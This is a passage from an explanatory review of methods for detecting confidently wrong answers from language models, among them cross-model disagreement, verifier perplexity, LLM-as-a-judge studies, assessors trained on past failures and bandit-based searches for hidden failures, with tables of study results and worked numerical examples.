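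*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Part of this correlation is automatic, because all three forecasts are compared with the same outcome. Three forecasters who gave about 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors without being confident about any of them. So although the correlation is good evidence that asking all three models adds little, it is only weak evidence that they make the same confident mistakes.

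The clearest evidence of identical errors in free text comes from code, because two models are unlikely to invent the same name by chance. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined hallucinations in Rust code, where packages are called crates. It found that 55% of the hallucinated modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other hallucinations. For a typical pair of models, the Jaccard similarity (the number of shared hallucinations divided by the number of distinct hallucinations across both models) was 0.44 for modules and 0.16 for the rest. If both models made the same number of errors, about 61% of each model's hallucinated modules were also produced by the other, compared with 28% of its other hallucinations.

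### Same answer, both confident

On HELM, two wrong models agreed 60% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. HELM's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions Llama got right. An error also counted as shared only if Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer in every sample. If Llama was wrong on 40% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, matched Qwen's answer in 40% of those cases, and was fully consistent in 60% of the matches, it would share 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6% of the errors. These rates are invented, but none would be surprising for a larger model that writes its own answers.

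The overlap of confident errors can also be much higher. In Ding's small cross-company check, when gpt-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, the average agreement among repeated samples was about 0.85 for gpt-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so most of these shared errors were confident for both models. But each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong. All were hard four-option questions, and some may have had wrong answer keys.

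Neither figure is a general rate. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models of very different sizes, and it probably understates the overlap between two equally capable models. Ding's figure probably overstates it, since GPQA's wrong options are written to mislead. The large studies by Kim and colleagues and Manrique and colleagues record which option each model chose but not how confident it was. CAPA gives more weight to agreement when both models are confident, but it averages this over all questions, including those the models get right, so it doesn't isolate shared confident errors.

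Whether models share a confident error should depend on its cause. If a false association is common in public text, models from different companies have probably all learned it and should give the same wrong answer. The results for Rust fit this. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to confuse modules in similar ways, while the other hallucinations depend more on context. Guesses about obscure facts should vary more between models, even where training has made each model repeat its own guess. Failed recall should also overlap less, unless the prompt that makes one model fail has the same effect on the other.

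## Can a second model expose a confident error?

A second model can give a warning only if it reacts to a question differently from the first. There are two ways to look for such a difference without answers graded as right or wrong. One compares the two models' answers to the same question, and the other measures how much probability the second model gives to the words of the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe also uses a second model's reaction, but it has to be trained on graded answers.

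### Comparing answers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure disagreement within a model and between models on the same scale. Let s(a, b) be the similarity in meaning of two answers, with 1 for identical ones. The model under test gives n answers r₁ to rₙ to a question. Its uncertainty is one minus the average similarity of those answers to each other:

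U_within = 1 − (1/n²) Σ s(r_k, r_j).

Each of m other models also answers n times. If q_j⁽ⁱ⁾ is the j-th answer from the i-th of these models, the total uncertainty is

U_total = 1 − (1/(m·n²)) Σ s(r_k, q_j⁽ⁱ⁾),

and the uncertainty between models is the difference, U_between = U_total − U_within.

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, and this answer has an average similarity of 0.6 to the other models' answers. Its within-model uncertainty is 0, and its between-model uncertainty is 0.4. If a less consistent model's answers also have an average similarity of 0.6 to the other models' answers, but only 0.7 to each other, its within-model uncertainty is 0.3 and its between-model uncertainty is 0.1. Between-model uncertainty is therefore highest when a model consistently gives an answer that differs from the others'.

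The experiment used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the compute equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. A larger Llama model marked the answers against an answer key.

They then took the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty within the model, about 250 in all. The wrong answers in this group had clearly higher uncertainty between models than the right ones. The paper shows this as two distributions and doesn't report what share of the errors a given threshold would catch. The group pools all the tasks, so some of the difference could come from easy tasks where every model gives much the same right answer. But they found a similar pattern within separate tasks among the most confident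 third of answers.

Some earlier methods save effort by consulting a second model only when the first one's answers vary. If these results hold, they skip the second model in the cases where it would help most.

The next table gives the AUROC on all answers for six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Within the model | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
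| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total measure beat the within-model measure on average in every task, but some of the gains are less reliable than they look. On CoQA, each model made only three to seven errors in 100 questions. On HotpotQA, the models made many more errors, getting about 63% of all questions right. Declining to answer the most uncertain fifth raised accuracy on the rest to 69% with the total measure and 66% with the within-model one.

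More samples from the same model did not close the gap. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.89. The method also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The method helped least on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and QASPER. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of phrasing a right answer, which make models look as if they disagree when they don't. That is plausible for long answers. But TruthfulQA includes many popular misconceptions, and all five models may have learned the same ones. The measured disagreement between them would then be low on the errors the method is meant to find. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

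Confident models disagree often enough to make comparing them worthwhile. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which compares the verdicts of leading models on a set of claims, reports that the models state high confidence on most answers yet disagree at least as often. They agreed far more often on claims where every model was confident. This is encouraging if the shared verdicts are right, but agreement alone can't show that they are.

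### Measuring the verifier's surprise

Reading an existing answer takes the second model a single pass, so it costs less than generating a new one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compute two numbers from that pass. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures surprise in the technical sense of low probability:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ),

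where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the first model's answer, and p_v is the verifier's probability for each one. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1/p_v. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, one year late. If the verifier gave "1942" a probability of 0.02, CMP would be 50. With a probability of 0.9, it would be 1.1.

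Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average spread of the verifier's probabilities at the same positions:

CME = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_w p_v(w | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) log p_v(w | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where w runs over every token the verifier could write there. At the first token, CME doesn't depend on the answer at all, because the verifier has so far read only the question. If the verifier is sure that the answer is B, CME is low whether the first model wrote B or C. On one-letter answers, it therefore measures only how uncertain the verifier is about the question, and it can't reveal a clash between two confident models.

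Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points. TriviaQA appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once without.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
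|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| First model's own perplexity | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Verifier's P(True) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Verifier's own answer compared with the first | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

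The paper's abstract states that both cross-model signals outperform the first model's own, but this is clearly true only on MMLU and, by a smaller margin, on GSM8K. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's entropy did slightly better than either cross-model signal, and semantic entropy, which needs no second model, did best. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was true was nearly useless with models of this size.

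On GSM8K, comparing the two models' answers scored 0.90, while measuring the verifier's surprise scored only 0.62. This is probably because the verifier reads the first model's working before it reaches the final number. A wrong total that follows from the written steps is a plausible continuation, even for a model that would have calculated a different answer on its own. On MMLU the two methods scored almost the same, because the answer is a single letter and there is no working to follow.

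When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, CMP was on average nine times higher on questions that only OLMo got wrong than on the others, while OLMo's own entropy hardly differed. Part of this contrast is automatic, because if Llama's top choice is the right letter and OLMo chose another one, Llama must have given OLMo's letter a lower probability. CMP showed no such increase on questions that both models got wrong.

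Unfamiliar wording can also raise CMP even when the content is correct. If the verifier learned the answer under another name, it will assign a low probability to the first model's phrasing.

### A second model that has not learned from text

Two language models may share a misconception because they were trained on the same text. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compares a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost was trained on records of 8,000 hospital stays with known outcomes rather than on text. Both models predicted whether each of 300 hospital patients had acute kidney injury.

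With four worked examples in its prompt, Qwen was right for 68.3% of the patients. Its average stated confidence was 0.94, and this varied little between groups of patients. Without the examples, it identified none of the kidney injuries and still stated a confidence of 0.86. Nearly all its errors were therefore confident, which makes this study an unusually direct test of how many confident errors a second model can catch. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

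| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen right | 196 | 9 |
| Qwen wrong | 51 | 44 |

Qwen and XGBoost disagreed on 60 patients, and Qwen was wrong about 51 of them. Disagreement therefore exposed 54% of Qwen's 95 errors while flagging 4% of its correct answers. It was most effective when XGBoost was confident. Among the 105 patients for whom XGBoost's confidence was above 0.85, XGBoost was right about 99.0% and Qwen about 64.8%, so disagreement exposed at least 36 of Qwen's 37 errors.

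Dasula and colleagues describe this as an inverse difficulty effect, in which the language model does worst on the cases that are easiest for XGBoost. The name fits only part of the data, because Qwen was right on 73.8% of patients in the middle band of XGBoost's confidence but only 54.3% in the lowest band.

Although the two models are very different in kind, both were wrong on 44 patients, compared with about 17 expected if their errors were independent. Some patients are presumably hard to predict from these records by any method, however different the models are.

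The study also trained a calibrator to predict whether Qwen was right, mainly from how far the two models differed in the patient features they treated as important. The calibrator lowered the expected calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080, with an AUROC of 0.71. The plain disagreement in the table has an AUROC of about 0.75, so the calibrator made the probabilities more accurate but was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The study covered 300 patients, one task and one language model, and Dasula and colleagues call it preliminary.

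A more basic difficulty is that XGBoost was right about 82.3% of the patients, so a hospital that has it could use its predictions without Qwen. XGBoost also needed thousands of labelled cases before it could check anything.

### Verifiers that do not know the answer

The second model is usually another language model that grades the answer, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference solutions, and the study added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 responses.

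In the main test, a judge saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and had to choose the right one. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly | Answered wrongly, but shown an expert's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
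| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Agreement fell sharply on questions the judge had got wrong. Giving the judge an expert's solution restored most of the agreement, which suggests that it had fallen mainly because the judge lacked a correct answer, though some of these questions may also be harder to grade. With an expert's solution, even the small Qwen model could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

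Having the judge write its own answer first made its grading worse on questions it didn't know. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it answered correctly but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it answered incorrectly. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they used one model's answers to grade another's. The judges were also more likely to approve wrong responses if they had written them.

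A second model's training limits both methods of using it. A verifier that has learned the same false association as the first model will neither contradict the error nor assign it a low probability. A verifier that has learned nothing about the subject may contradict the error, but it will also contradict many right answers.

### A stronger verifier or a more different one?

A more capable verifier knows more answers, and one that differs more from the original model may repeat fewer of its mistakes. Both qualities are desirable, but the studies disagree about which matters more.

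Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They had models grade their own solutions, those of other models in their family (such as Qwen3) and those of other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is how much more accurate the approved answers are than all the answers:

gain = a·g / (a·g + (1 − a)·w) − a,

where a is the first model's accuracy, g is the share of its right answers that the verifier approves, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the verifier approves. The fraction is the accuracy one approaches by asking the first model again and again until the verifier accepts an answer.

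Gains were largest when a model from a different family did the checking and smallest when models checked themselves. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves partly because they already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

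The comparison isn't entirely fair to self-checking, because the gain depends on how much room there is for improvement. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the first model is right half the time, 75% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 25 points. If the first model is right 90% of the time, the gain with the same verifier is only about 6 points. When a strong model checks models from other families, those models are often weaker, so they make more mistakes, and their mistakes are probably easier to see. Lu and colleagues also found that the gain falls as the two models' solutions become more alike, which supports a real effect of similarity, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

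Gorbett and Jana argue that a different model of the same size is enough to expose confident errors on MMLU, and that it need not be more capable. They found almost no correlation between CMP's AUROC and the verifier's lead in accuracy (0.12, p = 0.71). However, their individual results suggest that a more capable verifier does help. The table gives CMP's AUROC on MMLU for several pairs of models, with each model's accuracy in brackets.

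| First model | Llama-1B (43%) | OLMo-7B (56%) | Llama-3-8B (62%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (42%) | 0.58 | – | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama-1B (43%) | – | – | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-7B (56%) | – | – | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B (56%) | – | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The cleanest test of whether a second model helps by being different, rather than more capable, is to pair equally accurate models from different families. Two pairs fit this description, Mistral with OLMo and the small Qwen with the small Llama, and both scored only 0.58. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.72. Most of the other pairs that Gorbett and Jana call same-sized differ in accuracy by 5 to 16 points.

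Using a verifier from a different family didn't help in the other rows either. The small Qwen's errors were easier to detect with the large Qwen than with the large Llama. For the small Llama, the large Llama was the better verifier, although the large Qwen was more accurate. This is a small number of pairs, and pairs from the same family may do better partly because they format answers alike. But the results don't support the idea that a verifier only needs to be different from the model it checks.

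On TriviaQA with a passage, verifiers with a bigger lead in accuracy over the first model tended to have a higher AUROC (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B, which was almost as accurate. CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana didn't test any verifier that was clearly weaker than the first model, but anyone checking the best available model would have to use a weaker verifier.

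A plausible reading is that a verifier must first be able to answer the questions the other model can't, and that among verifiers that can, those that differ from that model are somewhat more useful. General rankings are a poor guide to choosing a verifier. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, found that a model's Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons) doesn't predict how well it rejects wrong outputs.

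### Checks that need no shared knowledge

A verifier can check some answers without knowing the subject. A short program can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules, however the solver arrived at it. In the study by Lu and colleagues, verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, presumably because their solutions are often easier to check than to find.

Running code is an independent check because the output doesn't depend on what any model has learned, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on some later inputs, even though all had passed their tests. A proof checker is stricter because it checks every step, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

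For facts, the equivalent is to look the answer up. A chemistry reference would expose the hydrogen gas error even if every available model repeated it. The expert solutions in the study by Krumdick and colleagues worked in much the same way, but the study also shows that a wrong reference can make judges less accurate. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference solution, 0.69 with a correct one and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

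Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a widely used benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. If a second model checks an answer against a reference that a model wrote, or against a retrieved page that repeats the answer's misconception, the check is not independent of the error.

### From all errors to confident ones

In the worked example, 60 of the 700 answers above the confidence threshold are wrong. Suppose a verifier flags half of these errors and 10% of the 640 correct answers.

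| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Right | 64 | 576 | 640 |
| Total | 94 | 606 | 700 |

A person who reads the 94 flagged answers finds 30 errors, so about two flags in three are false alarms. Reading them is still worthwhile, because 94 answers chosen at random from the 700 would contain about eight errors. Of the 606 unflagged answers, 95.0% are right, compared with 91.4% of all 700, but this is below the model's average confidence of 97%.

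Calculating these numbers requires the verifier's rates on confident answers, but most studies report a single figure for all answers. Two verifiers with the same overall figure can perform very differently in use. In the example, 140 of the model's 200 errors were below the confidence threshold.

| | Flagged among 140 doubtful errors | Flagged among 60 confident errors | Flagged among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
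| Verifier A | 126 (90%) | 9 (15%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Verifier B | 84 (60%) | 51 (85%) | 135 (67.5%) |

If a person already checks every answer below the threshold, verifier A's 126 flags on those answers add nothing. Verifier A leaves 51 confident errors unflagged, and verifier B leaves 9. A verifier would resemble A if it had low confidence on the same hard questions as the first model and had learned the same misconceptions.

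An overall figure can also make a useful signal look weak. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues' between-model measure had an AUROC of 0.60 by itself, compared with 0.77 for the within-model measure. This is partly because the between-model measure falls when the first model is uncertain, so it misses low-confidence errors that the first model's own signals already reveal. Missing those errors doesn't matter when only confident answers are being checked.

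The false alarm rate can differ between the groups too. Right answers above the threshold are probably easier on average, so a capable verifier may flag a smaller share of them than of all right answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can be biased when a judge is more reliable on some parts of a data set than on others, and its method allows for separate error rates in each part.

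Estimating those rates requires graded answers, even if the verifier itself needs none. It also requires a fair number of confident errors, which are scarce in ordinary samples. A random sample of 100 answers from the worked example would contain only about six. Even with 60 confident errors, if a verifier flags 30, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 37% to 63%.

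## Can an assessor trained on past failures predict the confident ones?

The graded answers needed to measure how many confident errors a verifier catches can also be used to train an assessor. An assessor is a separate system that learns from a model's past successes and failures to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question. It doesn't read the model's answer, so it can make its prediction before the model runs.

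### How an assessor works

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. In the same year, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, applied it to language models. Each entry in their record has three parts: a description π of the model and its settings, a question μ, and a score r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The assessor learns to estimate

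p̂(r = 1 | π, μ),

the chance that this model will answer this question correctly. Almost any prediction method will do, as long as its inputs are available without running the model.

An assessor learns from outcomes, so it can reveal errors that the model's own signals don't show. In the worked example, the model gave 700 confident answers, of which 60 were wrong, and 42 of those errors were on 100 questions of one kind. The model was about as confident on those questions as on the rest. An assessor that can recognise that kind of question will learn from the record that the model gets only 58% of them right. A person who then reads those 100 answers will find 42 errors, compared with about nine in 100 confident answers chosen at random.

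The assessor doesn't need the right answer to any of the new questions. For the same reason, it can't separate the 42 wrong answers in that group from the 58 right ones. If the 60 errors followed no pattern in the questions, it would have nothing to learn.

One can set a maximum error rate and count how many questions the assessor must reject to stay within it, instead of ranking the answers. Suppose the assessor gives one score to the 100 suspicious questions and a higher one to the other 600. To bring the error rate on the 700 from 8.6% down to 5%, it has to reject 68 of the suspicious questions. For 3%, it has to reject all 100. It can't reach 1%, because the remaining 600 all have the same score and it can't rank them.

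This measure depends on the model as well as the assessor. If a model is right on 80% of questions and an assessor predicts its failures perfectly, the pair can accept 84% of questions at an error tolerance of 5%. A model that is right on 90% of questions but fails unpredictably can't meet that tolerance on any share of them, so it is less safe to use despite being more accurate.

### Assessors compared with the model's own confidence

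Zhou and colleagues tested the method on data wrangling, which here meant converting spreadsheet entries such as dates, names and phone numbers to a standard format. They used four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 models from Google, with between zero and ten solved examples in each prompt. The assessor was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. It used simple features of the text, such as whether an entry contains digits or starts with a lower-case letter, along with the language model's size and the number of examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 194,000 records and tested it on another 38,000. All the records for any one entry went into the same set, so the assessor was never tested on an entry whose difficulty it could have learned from another model's results.

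The table compares the assessor with GPT-3's token probability.

| GPT-3 version | Right overall | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million parameters) | 52% | 0.901 | 0.908 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 58% | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 63% | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 69% | 0.917 | 0.944 |
| All four together | 60% | 0.916 | 0.929 |

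The assessor performed nearly as well as the model's own signal without seeing any answers, although the gap was widest for the largest model. Its probabilities were also less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.135, compared with 0.110 for the model's signal. Most of that difference came from poor calibration, which rescaling can fix.

Part of the high AUROC comes from the mix of prompts. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of solved examples in the prompt, so both signals score higher just by ranking prompts with ten examples above prompts with none. That doesn't help someone who always uses the same prompt and wants to know which entries will go wrong. The test entries also came from the same seven domains as the training entries.

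An assessor helps with confident errors only if it flags failures that the model's own token probability misses. Two signals with an AUROC near 0.92 could flag almost exactly the same failures, or each could catch some that the other misses. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) reports that, in earlier work, a small assessor could reject almost half of a much larger model's failures before that model was run. If token probability is also low on those failures, the assessor avoids running the model on them but reveals no confident errors.

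*Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) is a larger study that used over 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests for language models. The assessors outperformed the models' own confidence and the approach worked across model sizes, according to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025), which shares two authors with that study. This is better evidence than the data-wrangling test because the tasks are more varied. But it doesn't show that the assessors did better on confident errors, since their overall lead could have come entirely from ranking the doubtful answers better.

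Comparing an assessor with token probability is also unequal, because token probability is available only after the model has answered. The model's own estimate of whether it will succeed, given before it starts, is the closest equivalent to an assessor's prediction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) collected such estimates from Llama, GPT and Claude models for 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The study left out models that reason before responding, since they could have solved the task in their hidden reasoning before giving an estimate.

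Stated confidence may not be the best self-rating for predicting a model's failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate themselves on confidence and six other scales across 38 tasks. Ratings of the effort required and of the model's own ability predicted failure at least as well as confidence did in most settings. Effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on tasks that need recall. An assessor that predicts failure better than stated confidence does may therefore be outperforming only a weak form of self-assessment.

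### What an assessor should learn to predict

An assessor can learn to predict whether an answer will be right, or to predict a score that also depends on the model's confidence, so that confident errors count more than hesitant ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied the choice of score on twenty prediction problems with tabular data, such as estimating the effort a software project will take. The models were ordinary statistical ones, not language models.

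Let r be the probability that a model gave to the right answer. With two possible answers, two common scores are

log score = ln r and quadratic score = −(2r² − 4r + 1).

A model that gave the right answer a probability of 1% gets a log score of −4.6, and one that gave it 0.1% gets −6.9. Their quadratic scores are nearly the same, at −0.96 and −1.00. An assessor trained on log scores therefore gets a much stronger signal from the most confident mistakes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that this could make the assessor more sensitive to those mistakes. In their experiments, training on the log score and converting the predictions afterwards helped even when the aim was to predict the quadratic score.

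However, a score that gives extreme errors *less* weight worked best on problems where the model predicts a number. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reason that extreme errors on these problems are mostly noise, which an assessor can't learn to predict. Wrong answer keys create the same danger, so extra weight on confident errors should help only after someone has checked that they are errors. If a model gives a correct answer a probability of 99.9% and the key is wrong, its log score will be among the worst in the data.

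### Giving the model a difficulty estimate

An assessor's prediction could also go to the model itself, as a warning that the question is hard. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, tested a version of this with 20 models and 100 questions from MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, which works out the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that model i answers question q correctly is

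P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − b_q)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and b_q is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. GPT-5, the ablest of the models with an ability of 1.68, would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 84% of the time.

Each model then saw its own answer and stated the probability that it was wrong. Chen and colleagues compared this number, ĉ, with the error probability e = 1 − P from the Rasch model. Their measure, the latent confidence alignment error (LCAE), is the average over all questions of

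−[e · log ĉ + (1 − e) · log(1 − ĉ)].

Lower is better. If e is 20%, stating 20% costs 0.50 and stating 2% costs 0.80.

In one condition, the models also saw the question's average error probability across all models, as a difficulty signal. In another, they could reflect on their answer step by step, and a third condition combined the two. The table gives the LCAE for five of the models.

| Model | Ability | No help | Reflection | Difficulty signal | Both |
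|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.45 | 4.13 | 5.87 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Across the 20 models, the difficulty signal lowered the LCAE by 0.67, while reflection alone had no significant effect. Neither reflection nor the signal, which warns that a question is hard but doesn't supply the missing fact, made the models' final answers significantly more accurate.

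A model that always stated a 50% chance of error would have an LCAE of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), whatever the questions. Every score in the table is higher, and therefore worse, even with both kinds of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second most capable model but had by far the highest LCAE without help, probably because it often stated an error probability at or close to zero.

The benefit of the difficulty signal is also partly circular, because Chen and colleagues computed the signal from the same difficulty values they used to grade the self-assessments. A model could improve its score just by copying the signal. They acknowledge that deriving the signal from the evaluated models may introduce bias. An assessor in real use would have to estimate the difficulty of questions whose answers nobody has graded.

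For confident errors, a more serious problem is that the Rasch model gives each question the same difficulty for every model. Suppose a question has a difficulty of −1 because most models answer it correctly. GPT-5's estimated chance of error is then 6%. If GPT-5 gets the question wrong and states a 6% chance of error, it receives the best possible LCAE score. A blind spot specific to one model can therefore be scored as good self-assessment. Difficulty estimates from other models would be more useful for misconceptions that most models share, because those models' failures would mark the question as hard.

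### Failures missing from the record

An assessor can have the same blind spot as the model it assesses. Suppose the cat and dog classifier's training pictures and the record used to train its assessor both include white cats but no white dogs. The classifier then mistakes a white dog for a cat, and the assessor predicts success because it has learned that the classifier succeeds on white animals.

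Assessors become less accurate on questions unlike those in their record. *100 instances is all you need* presents a single assessor for many models, which represents each new model by its results on a small set of reference questions. It predicted success about as well as assessors built for one model when the kinds of question were familiar, but its predictions were worse on unfamiliar kinds. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they trained models to predict their own success.

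The assessor's training record can also leave out some kinds of prompt. The hydrochloric acid error appeared only after a child's request for help, so a record with only the bare question would have contained a success. To predict failed recall, an assessor needs a record that includes prompts as people actually write them.

One way to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar questions is to describe them by the capabilities they require instead of by their subject or wording. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents a method that does this, called AI Evaluation with Demand Levels. It rates tasks on a broad set of capabilities, including reasoning and domain knowledge, and compares these demands with a profile of the model's strengths to predict its performance on new tasks. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* describes 18 scales for rating these demands. The underlying study, *General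 Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Demand ratings should help most when a model fails because a task is too demanding for it. They are less promising when the cause is a false association. The question of what gas hydrochloric acid gives off requires about as much chemistry as many questions that models answer correctly, so its ratings would give little reason to expect a failure. To predict confident errors, an assessor would also need information about which particular questions mislead the model.

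### Searching for unrecorded failures

An assessor can't learn from the missing failures until someone finds them. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search that starts with a pool of unlabelled cases and keeps only those that the classifier assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 65%. The search then selects a limited number of these for a person to label.

The first step divides the pool into groups of cases that have similar features and similar confidence scores. A short rule describes each group, such as the presence of certain patches in an image. The second step treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to learn which machine pays best while playing. The search labels one case from each group, then repeatedly draws from the group i with the highest value of

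ūᵢ + √(2 log N / Nᵢ),

where ūᵢ is the average reward from that group so far, Nᵢ is the number of cases labelled in it and N is the total over all groups. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the labelling. The second term is large for groups that the search has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them.

Suppose ten labels in each of two large groups reveal four errors in the first and none in the second. The rule then chooses the first group. If errors keep appearing there at the same rate, and labelling costs are ignored, the rule returns to the second group after about 25 more labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give old results less weight as a group shrinks, because each labelled case leaves the pool and changes the share of errors among those that remain.

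They tested the method on Amazon reviews, two sets of short texts, and pictures of cats and dogs, with a labelling budget of 20% of the pool. The picture test was a real version of the white dog example. The search drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the classifier had never seen, and less often from white cats, which it had. It came closer to the reward of an ideal search than three other methods did: choosing pictures at random, choosing those least like the training data, and choosing those with the lowest confidence.

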